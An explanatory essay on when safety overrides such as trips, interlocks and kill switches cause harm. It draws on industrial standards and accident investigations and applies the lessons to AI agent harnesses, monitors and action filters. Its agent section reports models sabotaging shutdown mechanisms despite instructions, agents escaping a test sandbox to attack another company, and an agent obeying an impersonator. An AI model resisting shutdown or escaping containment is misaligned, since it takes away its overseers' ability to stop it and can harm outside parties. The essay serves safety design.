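# When the safety override becomes the hazard in automated AI agents

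## What is a safety override, and what does it assume?

A safety override is any mechanism that takes control away from normal operation to prevent harm. Examples include the stop button beside an escalator, the valve that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the flame goes out, and the brake that halts a train after its driver passes a red signal. Lawmakers have long required such devices. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, traces one American requirement to 1893, when Congress made railways fit their trains with continuous brakes. Overrides have prevented many accidents, but some have caused accidents, and workers have switched off others that were there to protect them.

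AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers or in the physical world with little human supervision, now have overrides too. Their designers face problems that plant engineers have studied for decades, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from those engineers.

### A tank, a sensor and a valve

When a pump fills a storage tank with petrol, a control system normally measures the level and stops the pump once the tank is full enough. If the control system fails and the petrol keeps flowing, a second, separate set of equipment can stop it. This equipment consists of a level sensor near the top of the tank, a small safety computer (the logic solver), and a shutdown valve on the inlet pipe (the final element). When the level passes a fixed mark, the logic solver closes the valve and stops the pump. Together, the sensor, logic solver and valve make up a safety instrumented system. Vaudrey and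 de Salis (2017), in *Functional Safety*, give this high-level shutdown as the typical case of a barrier that needs no human action.

The main standard for such systems in chemical plants and refineries is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The free version is the 2003 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued unchanged as *Functional Safety* (2009). The IEC has since replaced that text, as it states in the foreword to its own *Functional Safety* (2017), which combines the second edition of 2016 with a later amendment. *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), a white paper from the process-safety firm Primatech, lists the differences, including new and rewritten definitions and new duties, such as assessing how an attacker might get at the safety system. It is therefore worth checking any particular clause against the current edition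 before relying on it.

A trip is an automatic shutdown triggered when a measured value crosses a limit. Trips are rarely the only defence. *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020) shows the trip as one of several steps between normal operation and an explosion. Its example is a pressure vessel that normally runs at 3 bar and can withstand 5 bar. At 3.5 bar, an alarm sounds and an operator should act. At 3.75 bar, the trip closes a valve, and at 4 bar, a mechanical relief valve opens.

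An interlock prevents an action from starting until stated conditions hold, whereas a trip stops something already under way. A common example is an electrical cabinet whose door opens only when the power is off, and whose power comes on only when the door is shut.

If a fault in the tank's sensor makes the inlet valve close while the tank is half empty, engineers call that a false trip or spurious trip. The 2003 edition lists it as another name for a "safe failure". "Safe" here means that the safety system can still do its job, but the plant may be worse off. Vaudrey and de Salis point out that every false trip adds a shutdown and a start-up, and that industrial accidents happen more often during these than in steady running.

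A bypass is the deliberate disabling of a safeguard, either temporarily or permanently. Bypasses often have a legitimate purpose. Vaudrey and de Salis give the example of a pump that cannot start unless someone temporarily suspends its low-pressure trip. Schneider Electric, which sells safety equipment, notes that plants also use bypasses for testing and repair, and that they go by other names, including inhibits, suppressions and forcing. The hazard remains while the protection is disabled, and the 2016 clauses that the engineering firm Kenexis quotes call for keys or passwords to keep unauthorised people from using the bypass switch.

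The last term is process safety time, the interval between the start of a dangerous fault and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. For example, if petrol enters the tank at 10 cubic metres a minute and the ordinary controller fails to stop the pump with 60 cubic metres of room left, the process safety time is six minutes, after which the tank overflows. If the trip point is set where 20 cubic metres of room remain, the level reaches it after four minutes, leaving two minutes for the sensor, logic and valve to act. A valve that takes thirty seconds to close could let in up to 5 cubic metres more. As Primatech explains the 2016 definition, the interval depends only on the process, so a faster computer does not lengthen it. The safety function has to finish its work within that interval, with an allowance for any lag in the process.

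### De-energise to trip

A typical shutdown valve is designed to close if the power fails while the tank is filling. An electric current keeps a small control valve open, which maintains the air pressure that holds the shutdown valve open against a spring. When the current stops, the air escapes and the spring closes the inlet. The logic solver trips the system by switching off this current, so a cut cable, a blown fuse or a dead computer has the same effect. Engineers call this arrangement "de-energise to trip", and Goteti specifies it for the valve on his pressure vessel. In its guide to Europe's machinery rules, the European Commission recommends the same principle for the brakes and clamps that hold up moving parts. They should grip when the power fails, or draw on a spring or a reservoir of compressed air.

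A drawback of this arrangement is that each of those faults also causes a false trip. The arrangement also depends on a decision someone made years earlier about which state is safe. The inlet valve on a petrol tank should close, but closing the cooling-water valve on a hot reactor would be disastrous, so the designer would reverse that valve's spring so that it opens instead.

Loss of a signal raises the same issue as loss of power. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 (European text: the IEC's *BS EN 60204-1:2018*, 2018) requires a radio-controlled machine to stop automatically once it has been out of contact for a set time. According to a note in the standard, the machine may first have to go to a predetermined state so that the automatic stop doesn't create a hazard of its own. A crane with a load above a walkway would be an example.

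### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1 also sorts stops into three categories, summarized in Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately and lets the machine coast to rest. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows under control, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control but leaves the power on afterwards. Category 0 is usually fine for a ventilation fan. A heavy spindle that would coast for a minute stops sooner if its own motor brakes it, so category 1 is the better choice. A robot arm holding something heavy may need power to stay in place.

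*Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for stopping in danger. The IEC standard is less strict. It requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, but allows an exception where cutting the power would add a risk. The machine may then stay powered at standstill, provided that something monitors the standstill and safely removes the power if the standstill fails. The European Commission's simplest reason for the exception is that parts of the machine might fall. The Commission adds that cooling systems and dust extractors may have to keep running through an emergency stop. It also accepts that some machines should have no emergency stop, because stopping faster than normal might topple them or break them up. Even for ordinary machinery, then, an engineer has to show that switching it off is safe.

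### What every override takes for granted

The tank's shutdown valve helps only if five things are true. The same five apply to any other override.

1. A safe state exists: a condition in which the hazard cannot develop, and which can last for as long as necessary. A full, sealed tank is one, and can sit there for weeks. An aircraft at altitude has nothing comparable. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 has a looser definition, and a note to it concedes that some safe states last only while the process remains under continuous control.

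2. The override can reach the safe state in time. Process safety time sets the limit for a plant, and braking distance sets it for a train; as Perez observes, no rule can shorten the time a train needs to stop, though a speed limit can make that time sufficient.

3. The sensor is right. A float that has stuck halfway shows a half-full tank while petrol runs down the outside. Engineers can plan for a sensor that fails visibly. In Goteti's design a bad signal from the pressure gauge starts a repair timer, and the valve closes if the timer runs out. A reading that is wrong but plausible starts no timer.

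4. The override is independent of what it guards. If the trip takes its reading from the same sensor as the ordinary controller, one stuck float defeats both.

5. Stopping harms nobody else. Shutting the tank's inlet while the pump still runs sends the pressure back up the pipe. A halted train holds up the trains behind it. On an escalator, Perez notes, a stop that nobody needed can injure the riders.

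Independence is the assumption that engineers put numbers on, and the arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. In Goteti's example the ordinary pressure control fails about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The relief valve fails on one demand in a hundred, and so does the trip. He assumes that escaping gas always finds something to ignite it. The expected frequency of an explosion is then

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year,

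or once in 100,000 years, which meets the target he has set for an accident that kills one person. But multiplying the figures is legitimate only if the failures have nothing to do with one another. Suppose instead that a single cause, say a blocked connection to the vessel, disables the trip on every occasion when it disables the relief valve. The last factor drops out, and the answer becomes once in 1,000 years. The plant is a hundred times more dangerous, and each device on its own still has the same failure rate as before.

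Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause defeats several safeguards, or stops several systems, together. It is easy to introduce by accident. Primatech gives an example of equipment that does not count as independent, even though it looks like a second line of defence: a backup controller that runs alongside the main one, ready to take over.

### What an AI agent consists of

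An AI agent, such as one that pays a company's suppliers, has four parts that matter here. The model is the trained neural network, which only takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it, which feeds the model its instructions and the day's invoices, reads the model's output, and acts on it. The tools are the services the harness can operate on the model's behalf, in this case a mailbox, the purchase records, and the bank's payment service. The credentials are the passwords and digital keys that authorize the harness to use those services.

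The model and the harness work in a loop. The model produces a request to pay a supplier 4,200 euros. The harness recognises the request, sends the order to the bank with the company's credential, and adds the bank's reply to the model's next input. The model then produces another request, and the loop continues until no invoices are left.

Perez, a law professor who studies how societies arrange to stop dangerous technologies, concludes that a person can always halt an agent at the harness, whatever text the model produces, by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. When a model produces a request to send an email, for example, the email goes out only if the program holding the account carries out the request. The harness is therefore where the agent's equivalent of a plant's shutdown valve belongs. This is slightly too simple, because in a deployed system several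 programs at different companies may share the harness's work, and stopping one can leave activity running at another.

An instruction is a poor override because it isn't independent of the model it guards. A line telling the model to accept shutdown is one more piece of text for the model to process. This is like making the tank's trip a setting inside the controller that has just failed.

### Fallback, kill switch and action filter

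Overrides for agents come in three main kinds, each with a relative in industry.

An action filter is an interlock that checks each action an agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. For the payment agent, it might allow payments under 5,000 euros to known suppliers and hold everything else. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which catalogues software risks, already recommends narrow permissions and human approval before consequential actions. Perez says that neither measure stops a system already running.

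A kill switch, which is related to the emergency stop, is a control that halts the agent from outside, whatever the agent is doing. Perez distinguishes hard versions, which revoke the agent's identity and authorisations, from softer ones, which withdraw its tools or permissions. The European Union's AI Act requires that systems it classes as high-risk can be brought to a halt in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The Act doesn't specify what a safe state is for software or who may press the button. A stop button also depends on someone being willing to press it. In February 2026, a man lay caught at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston while riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without using the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

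A monitor can trigger the kill switch instead of a person, which makes the switch a trip with the monitor as its sensor. The time available to act may be short. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor caught 94.7 per cent of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Those few steps are an agent's closest equivalent to a process safety time, and a person who reads the alert an hour later has missed them.

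A fallback is what a system does instead of its task when it cannot safely continue. A driverless car, for example, pulls over. The payment agent might finish recording the current invoice, leave the others alone and notify the accounts department. Fallbacks resemble the category 1 and category 2 stops used on industrial machines. Like those controlled stops, which need power, a fallback needs some working part of the system to carry it out.

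The comparison with industry fails in two ways. The first is that software has no physical resting state. When power is removed from the tank, a spring closes the valve and gravity keeps the petrol where it is, so the plant ends up in a state its designers chose. Removing power from the payment agent's harness leaves the bank, the supplier and the ledger in whatever state they were in, and the ledger may be half updated. De-energise to trip therefore has no ready equivalent in software, and someone has to work out a safe state for each task.

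The other problem is that an agent, unlike a valve, can replan. When an action fails, the agent looks for another way to finish the job, and the obstacle it works around may be the safeguard. Perez reports experiments in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran thirteen models through more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete their task, in up to 97 per cent of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing text that takes priority over user messages, made most models more likely to resist shutdown.

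These situations were contrived, and the models, which included GPT-5 and o3, are no longer the newest. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless tasks, which Perez also cites, the rate for resisting shutdown was about 16 per cent, among the lowest of the kinds of misbehaviour it covered. There is now also evidence from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal security test escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet, where some 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's own defences stopped them.

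Agents can also be too obedient. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Designers of industrial trips, such as those that close the inlet valve on a petrol tank, have seldom had to consider who was giving the order.

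## How have shutdowns and protective systems caused accidents?

The assumptions behind safety overrides have failed in real plants and vehicles, and official investigators have traced the consequences, often minute by minute. At Lac-Mégantic, Fukushima and Torrance, and aboard Qantas flight 72, a shutdown or protective system worked more or less as designed and helped cause the accident. At Buncefield, in England, the safety trip that should have acted was not working.

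### A burning locomotive at Lac-Mégantic

Late on 5 July 2013, a driver working alone parked a train for the night on the main line at Nantes, Quebec. Its 72 tank cars held 7.7 million litres of crude oil, and the track sloped down towards the town of Lac-Mégantic, seven miles away. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* gives the forces, pressures and times for what happened next.

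The train had three types of brake. Hand brakes are set by turning a wheel on a car or locomotive, and they then hold without air or power. The independent brakes act only on the locomotives. Compressed air presses their shoes against the wheels, and because air leaks away, an engine has to keep running to replace it. The automatic brakes act on every vehicle, but they come on when the air pressure falls in a pipe that runs the length of the train.

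The driver tightened seven hand brakes, put on the independent brakes, shut down four of the five locomotives and left the leading one running. He then released the automatic brakes. The rules required him to check that the hand brakes could hold the train by themselves, but he left the independent brakes on during the check, so the train would have stayed put even if the hand brakes were too weak. Holding the train on that slope took about 146,700 pounds of force. The hand brakes supplied 48,600 and the independent brakes 215,500, so about four-fifths of the braking force depended on one running engine.

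That engine was in poor condition after a cheap repair, and it caught fire soon after the driver left for his hotel. Firefighters put the fire out by using the emergency fuel cut-off, then switched off the electrical breakers in the cab to keep it from reigniting. Both steps followed the railway's instructions. The railway could not reach anyone with mechanical experience, so it sent a track foreman. The traffic controller, on the telephone, knew that no engine was running. He also knew that a parked train should never depend on a running engine to hold it, and he assumed that the driver had set enough hand brakes.

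The engine stopped at 23:58. Fifteen minutes later the pressure in the locomotives' brake cylinders began to fall by about one pound per square inch a minute. By 00:58 it had dropped from 69 to 27, and the holding force was down to

97,400 (independent brakes) + 48,600 (hand brakes) = 146,000 pounds,

slightly less than the slope required. The train rolled away, reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic. The fires and explosions killed 47 people and destroyed 40 buildings. The locomotives ran on and came to rest on an uphill stretch beyond the town. About ninety minutes later, with the evacuation under way, some of them rolled back towards it.

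The Transportation Safety Board of Canada thought the runaway train would probably have stayed in place if either of two protective devices had activated. The automatic brakes respond to falling pressure, but their designers made them insensitive to slow changes so that ordinary fluctuations would not stop trains. The pressure had to fall by about three pounds a minute, and this leak lowered it by only one. The other device, the reset safety control, usually applies the brakes when someone opens the breakers. It was not wired to do so on this locomotive, and the industry had no standard way of wiring it.

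The shutdown rested on a false assumption that stopping the engine would harm nobody else. The firefighters were right to want a cold engine, which is safe, but this one was also supplying the brakes, and nobody at the scene had that in mind. They had an hour, a generous process safety time, in which someone could have started another locomotive. No train had ever run away from Nantes before, probably because crews had always left an engine running.

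The shutdown arguably only exposed a train that was already badly parked. The investigators calculated that without the air brakes it needed between 18 and 26 hand brakes, so even the company's minimum of nine would have been too few. Overrides often act on systems that have already drifted from their design, and the part someone switches off may have been making up for an earlier mistake.

### An isolation signal at Fukushima

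Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that needs no pump. Steam from the reactor flows into tubes surrounded by cool water, condenses, and runs back to the reactor by natural circulation. The steam pipe normally stands open, so opening a valve on the return pipe starts the system. The surrounding water lasts about eight hours before someone has to top it up, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A*.

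These pipes carry reactor steam out through the containment, the shell that keeps radioactive material in. If one broke outside the containment, steam would pour into the building. Each of the unit's two condenser loops therefore had four isolation valves and a detection circuit that closed them at signs of a break. The circuit followed the de-energise-to-trip principle, so if it lost its own power, it sent the same signal as it would for a broken pipe.

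When the earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, the reactor shut down automatically and the grid supply failed. The official investigation committee's chapter on the *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* (TEPCO is the company that ran the plant) includes an earlier use of the same principle, which did no harm. The reactor's protection system lost power, which set off an isolation signal that closed the main steam valves. A diesel generator started. Pressure rose behind the closed valves and at 14:52 started both condenser loops, as the designers had intended. The operators judged that the two loops would cool the reactor faster than the permitted 55 °C an hour, so they stopped both at about 15:03. Afterwards they used only one, opening and closing its return valve three times to hold the pressure steady.

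The tsunami arrived about fifty minutes after the earthquake and flooded the power supplies, including the batteries. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, in its *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011), concluded that the fail-safe circuits had fully or almost fully closed the condenser's isolation valves. The Science Council of Japan (2017) also estimated that the valves had almost completely closed and that the condenser did not work from then on.

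These are reconstructions, since nobody could watch the valves at the time. The valves had electric motors, which needed power to close as well as to open, so how far each valve moved depended on which supply failed first. The operators had probably also just shut the return valve as part of their routine. They had meant to reopen it within minutes, but couldn't without electricity.

The status lights had also gone out, and the operators and the emergency staff on the site and in Tokyo assumed that the condenser was still cooling the reactor. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations attributed this mistake to a poor understanding of the equipment, and judged that it delayed both pumping in water by other means and venting the containment. Explosions followed at units 1, 3 and 4, and more than 110,000 people left their homes. The committee thought it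 too early to say whether faster action could have prevented the explosions at units 1 and 3, so how much the valves contributed to the accident remains uncertain.

The failure came from treating a dead detector as a sign of a broken pipe. That is prudent if a leak is the worst thing that can happen, but here the pipes were intact and the electric pumps were out of action, so the reactor needed those valves open. A leak and a loss of cooling require opposite valve positions, and the designer has to choose one in advance for when power fails. The flood was also an unusual common-cause failure. It disabled the pumps directly and, through the isolation logic, shut off the cooler that could have worked without them.

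### Two days in "Safe Park"

A fluid catalytic cracking unit makes petrol by mixing heavy oil with a hot powdered catalyst. The powder circulates between a reactor full of hydrocarbon vapour and a regenerator, where air burns off the carbon deposited on the powder. The vapour is flammable, so it must not mix with the air. At ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, exhaust from the regenerator passed through an electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust with charged plates and gives off sparks in normal use.

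On 16 February 2015 the expander, a turbine on the air side, vibrated beyond its limit and tripped the unit into a standby mode that the company called Safe Park. The trip itself worked correctly. The slide valves between the reactor and regenerator closed, the oil feed stopped, and steam flowed into the reactor. Hydrocarbons remained in the main column (the distillation tower next to the reactor), and the precipitator stayed on. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) identifies two barriers that were then supposed to keep fuel and air apart: a plug of catalyst resting on a closed slide valve, and the steam, which had to keep the pressure in the reactor higher than in the main column.

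Over six years, abrasive powder had worn away about 16 square inches of the valve, and the catalyst plug drained through the gap within minutes. ExxonMobil classed this valve as safety-critical and tested it every four years by partly closing it while the unit ran. The test showed that the valve could move, but not that it could seal. The company's hazard review mentioned erosion but listed only a financial consequence, because the reviewers had considered normal operation and not standby.

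The unit stayed in Safe Park for two days while the staff tried to restart the expander and then prepared to open it for inspection. To open it, they reused a "Variance", an approved departure from the usual isolation rules, which engineers had written for a similar job in 2012. One manager took it to five others individually for approval. The Variance specified a minimum steam flow of 2,000 pounds an hour, a figure nobody had calculated. An operator asked whether the flow should be much higher, and his supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it.

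On the morning of 18 February, steam was escaping from a flange that workers had opened, so it was leaking through the worn valve. One manager wrote in meeting notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" The work continued. To let the workers approach the flange, a supervisor ordered the steam entering through the reactor's riser pipe cut from about 20,000 pounds an hour to about 7,500. This was still well above the written minimum, but a leaking heat exchanger had roughly doubled the pressure in the main column compared with 2012, and the steam could no longer hold back the hydrocarbons. They flowed through the reactor and the worn valve to the air side. A worker's gas alarm went off at 8:07, and several more at about 8:40. The operators then began an evacuation and raised the steam to 35,000 pounds an hour, but at 8:48 the precipitator ignited the mixture.

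Four contractors needed first aid for injuries suffered while running away. A large piece of debris landed on scaffolding around two tanks of hydrofluoric acid, which is lethal in small concentrations. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year. The Board estimated the cost to Californian motorists at $2.4 billion, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*.

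The first assumption, that a safe state exists and can last, failed here. ExxonMobil had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park but none for staying in it, although American regulations require operating procedures for temporary modes. The staff watched the valve's position and the steam flow, but safety depended on the depth of catalyst above the valve and the pressure difference between two vessels. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board argued that the company should have measured both, and that too small a pressure difference should have triggered a full shutdown. It also learned that some refineries fit a second slide valve used only for standby, so that daily use does not wear it out.

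The refinery's new owner has since written a Safe Park procedure. It has also changed the control logic so that the precipitator switches off when the main air blower stops, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*. This simple change alone would have removed the source of the spark.

### False readings at 37,000 feet

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising from Singapore towards Perth when it abruptly pitched nose-down. People without seat belts hit the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed within minutes, and the crew diverted to Learmonth, Western Australia. In its 2011 final report, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted at least 110 passengers and nine crew members injured, 12 of them seriously.

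The protective system responsible guards against stalls. A wing stalls, losing lift, when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. If the measured angle becomes dangerous, the A330's flight computers push the nose down. This flight was in no danger of stalling, but one of the aircraft's three air data units had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, including angles of attack of about 50 degrees when the true figure was about 2.

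The designers included three units because they expected some bad data. The computers compared the three readings and normally used the average of the first two for control. When one of those two jumped away from the others, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds, so a single spike was harmless. But if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers treated it as valid data. The average of 50 and 2 degrees is 26 degrees, far into the range where the protection acts. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond at first.

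This accident is the hardest case of assuming that the sensor is right. The faulty unit kept sending data and did not report its fault until too late. Adding more sensors would not have directly fixed the problem, because two other units worked correctly throughout. The weakness was in the rule for combining the readings, which failed on a pattern of timing that nobody had tested. Airbus later rewrote the rule.

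The Bureau could also say how rare the event was, which accident investigators usually cannot do. A330 and A340 aircraft had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only known time the flaw had altered an aircraft's path. That rate was acceptable under the standards regulators use to certify aircraft.

### How far should a shutdown go?

ExxonMobil's managers could have ended the danger at Torrance by shutting the cracking unit down completely. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found several reasons why they did not. A unit restarts faster from Safe Park, so production resumes sooner. The company also believed that a full shutdown was an unusual operation that might expose its staff to greater hazards, and there is evidence that this is true of shutdowns in general.

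The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, says process safety incidents are five times as frequent during start-up as during normal operation. The Chemical Safety Board has repeated the figure in its guidance on start-ups and shutdowns. This may be because, during a start-up, temperatures and levels pass through ranges where they don't normally stay, and operators have to bypass some trips and do by hand what the control system usually does. The explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 happened during a start-up.

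The figure is hard to use, however, because it's unclear what it compares. Suppose a plant spends 5 per cent of its hours starting up. If "five times" refers to incidents per hour, start-ups account for about a fifth of all incidents. If it refers to the total number of incidents, start-ups account for five-sixths, and an hour of start-up is 95 times as dangerous as an ordinary hour. The figure also mixes planned start-ups with recoveries from trips. It is consistent with Vaudrey and de Salis's warning about restarts, but it doesn't show how much risk a trip adds.

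The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has considered in more detail which condition a reactor should be kept in during repairs, known as its end state. American reactors operate under licence conditions called technical specifications. If a safety system is out of order for longer than these allow, the operator has to shut the reactor down. Traditionally, that meant going all the way to cold shutdown, with the water below boiling point. The Commission accepted an industry proposal, TSTF-423, to let boiling-water reactors stop at hot shutdown instead while certain systems are repaired.

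The argument is that, for some faults, the risk of fuel damage is lower if the reactor stays hot than if operators take it to cold shutdown. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the reactor needs cooling in either state. A hot reactor still makes steam, which can drive pumps. One example is the reactor core isolation cooling system, which the American Nuclear Society describes as a turbine and pump that run on steam. To reach cold shutdown, operators have to lower the pressure, which makes the steam-driven pumps unavailable. They also have to realign valves and start a separate cooling system that depends on electric power, and each of those steps can go wrong. If the grid then fails, fewer ways of cooling the fuel are left.

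That conclusion, like ExxonMobil's, favours stopping halfway. But the nuclear analysts considered each broken system separately and listed what would still be available in each state, and a nuclear plant has to assess and manage its risk for as long as it stays partly shut down. At Torrance, the loss of the catalyst plug changed what was available, and nobody repeated the comparison. Whether a partial stop is the safer choice can depend on the fault, even within the same plant.

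### The dead switch at Buncefield

None of this is a reason to do without trips. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing by pipeline into a storage tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London. The tank had a level gauge and a separate high-level switch. At about three in the morning, the gauge stuck. British regulators later reported that it had already stuck 14 times in just over three months.

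The petrol level kept rising while the display stayed frozen. The high-level switch should have stopped the filling, but it was not working. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the operating position, and the people who installed and maintained the switch had left the padlock off because they did not understand what it was for. The tank began to overflow at 05:37. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and a cloud of vapour spread across the site and beyond it before exploding at 06:01. More than 40 people were hurt, but nobody died, probably because it was early on a Sunday.

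The gauge failed about two and a half hours before the tank overflowed, so even a slow trip would have been fast enough. Everyone at the depot assumed the switch on the tank worked. Nobody had decided to disable it, unlike the safeguards that people bypass because they are tired of false trips.

Artificial intelligence has so far had more trouble with missing stops than with shutdowns that cause harm, as at Torrance. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases he kept, nothing stopped the system. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene, but no one had clear legal authority. With vehicles, robots and other systems that act physically or autonomously, the technical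 ability to stop them was mostly absent. Stops became more common as the systems' autonomy increased.

These proportions, however, come from a database of harms, which usually omits cases where an operator halted an agent before it did any damage. Although the 80 per cent figure describes recorded harms reasonably well, it is therefore a poor estimate of how often a stop is missing when someone needs one.

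### What accident reports cannot count

The industrial record has the same gap. Investigators write hundreds of pages about a shutdown that ends in an explosion, but when a trip closes a valve and the plant restarts the next day, the result is a line in a maintenance log that outsiders seldom see. The rate of harm per trip would be no easier to estimate with more cases, such as power cuts that protective relays have spread across a grid, or the Cruise driverless car that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in 2023.

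To judge whether a trip is worth having, a designer would need four quantities. Let *d* be the share of trips in which the danger was real, and *H* the average harm that a trip then prevents. Let *c* be the share of trips that cause harm themselves, and *K* the average size of that harm. The expected benefit of one trip is then

*d* × *H* − *c* × *K*.

An accident report describes *K* in great detail for one event and gives almost no information about the other three. Suppose one kind of trip has acted 1,000 times across an industry and caused two accidents. If the danger was real 50 times, and each time would have led to an accident of similar size, the trip has prevented 25 accidents for every one it caused. If the danger was real only once, the trip has caused twice as many accidents as it prevented. In both cases, the published record would consist of two detailed accident reports.

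Some industries have better data. Aviation records flight hours, so the Australian investigators could compare one event with 28 million hours of flight. But flight hours don't measure how often the same stall protection saved an aircraft. American nuclear operators must report unplanned reactor trips, and analysts use those reports to estimate how often dangerous sequences of events begin. Refineries and railways do not publish data this complete.

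Accident reports are also weak at dividing up responsibility. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada listed 18 causes and contributing factors for Lac-Mégantic, and only a few of them concern the engine shutdown. The others include the hand brakes, the repair, the training and the regulator. A study of railway management could treat the shutdown as a detail. The accident is a legitimate example of a harmful override, because the train would not have moved that night if the engine had kept running. But using it this way means selecting one cause among many, and the four accidents in which an override did harm are included here because they fit the question.

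Case reports explain how failures happen. A single well-documented accident is enough to show that a failure is possible and which assumption allowed it. A designer can then check for that assumption without knowing how common the failure is. For an AI agent, the checks might look like this.

| Accident | Assumption that failed | Question for an agent designer |
|---|---|---|
| Lac-Mégantic, 2013 | Stopping one component affects only that component | What else relies on this process continuing to run, and what will take over that job when it stops? |
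| Fukushima Daiichi unit 1, 2011 | A missing signal means the fault that the designers feared most | If the monitor or the permission service goes silent, what does the harness do, and does that also block the tools needed for recovery? |
| Torrance, 2015 | Standby is safe for as long as anyone needs it | Which measurement confirms that a paused agent is still harmless, and which reading forces a full stop? |
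| Qantas flight 72, 2008 | Data that have passed the checks are true | Can a brief run of false readings set off a drastic intervention before anyone can correct it? |
| Buncefield, 2005 | An installed trip is a working trip | When did someone last use the kill switch to stop a running agent, and confirm that everything had stopped? |

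## How do false trips lead people to switch safeguards off?

Nobody decided to disable the high-level switch at Buncefield, but people elsewhere have deliberately disabled safeguards, often because the safeguards kept interrupting safe work. These interruptions are hard to avoid when real danger is rare, even with an accurate detector.

### Fifty false blocks for each true one

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and one of them is harmful. An action filter catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. On an average day it makes 0.95 true blocks and

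9,999 × 0.005 ≈ 50 false ones.

Someone who investigates every block will find a real danger in about one of every 54. The filter wrongly blocks only one harmless action in 200, but the agent takes 9,999 harmless actions a day. The frequency of the danger, called its base rate, affects the result as much as the quality of the detector does. If the agent took ten harmful actions a day instead of one, about one block in six would be genuine.

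A person who has released fifty harmless actions in a row will expect the next block to be false too. They will be right 98 per cent of the time, which makes the habit hard to train away.

An obvious remedy is to add a second filter whose errors are independent of the first one's. If the harness blocks an action when either filter flags it, a harmful action gets through only when both filters miss it, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time. The pair then catches 99.75 per cent of harmful actions and lets one through about every 400 days, but false blocks rise to about 100 a day. If the harness blocks an action only when both filters flag it, false blocks fall to about one every four days, because both filters must make a mistake about the same harmless action. However, the catch rate falls to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent, so a harmful action gets through about every ten days.

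With a third filter and a rule that at least two must object, the catch rate is 99.3 per cent, with about three false blocks every four days. This combination of a high catch rate and few false blocks depends heavily on the filters' errors being independent.

Two filters built on the same language model may well have the same blind spots. Suppose that neither can recognise 2 per cent of harmful actions, and that their other errors are still independent. Each filter misses 5 per cent overall, as before. The chance that both miss is now

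0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.021,

where 0.0306 is each filter's chance of missing an action of a kind it can recognise. Blocking when either objects now catches 97.9 per cent, and about eight times as many harmful actions get through as the independent figures promised.

The same thing happens with false blocks. Perhaps 0.2 per cent of harmless actions, such as a legitimate bulk deletion, look suspicious to both filters. A system that blocks an action only when both filters flag it then makes about 20 false blocks a day, compared with one every four days if the filters' errors were independent. Testing the filters separately would not reveal either problem, because each filter's error rates are unchanged. The designer has to run both filters on the same actions and count how often they are wrong together.

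### How plants vote

Plant engineers combine sensors in the same way and call it voting. In one-out-of-two voting (1oo2), either of two sensors can trip the plant. In two-out-of-three voting (2oo3), any two of the three must agree to trip it. A single sensor is written 1oo1.

Let λ be the rate at which a sensor fails unnoticed, leaving it unable to respond to a real danger, and let *T* be the time between tests. At time *t* after a test, the chance that the sensor has failed is about λ*t*, which rises steadily from zero to λ*T* and so averages λ*T*/2. A 1oo2 pair fails only if both sensors have failed, which has probability (λ*t*)² and averages (λ*T*)²/3. A 2oo3 group fails if any two sensors have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the average is three times as large, (λ*T*)².

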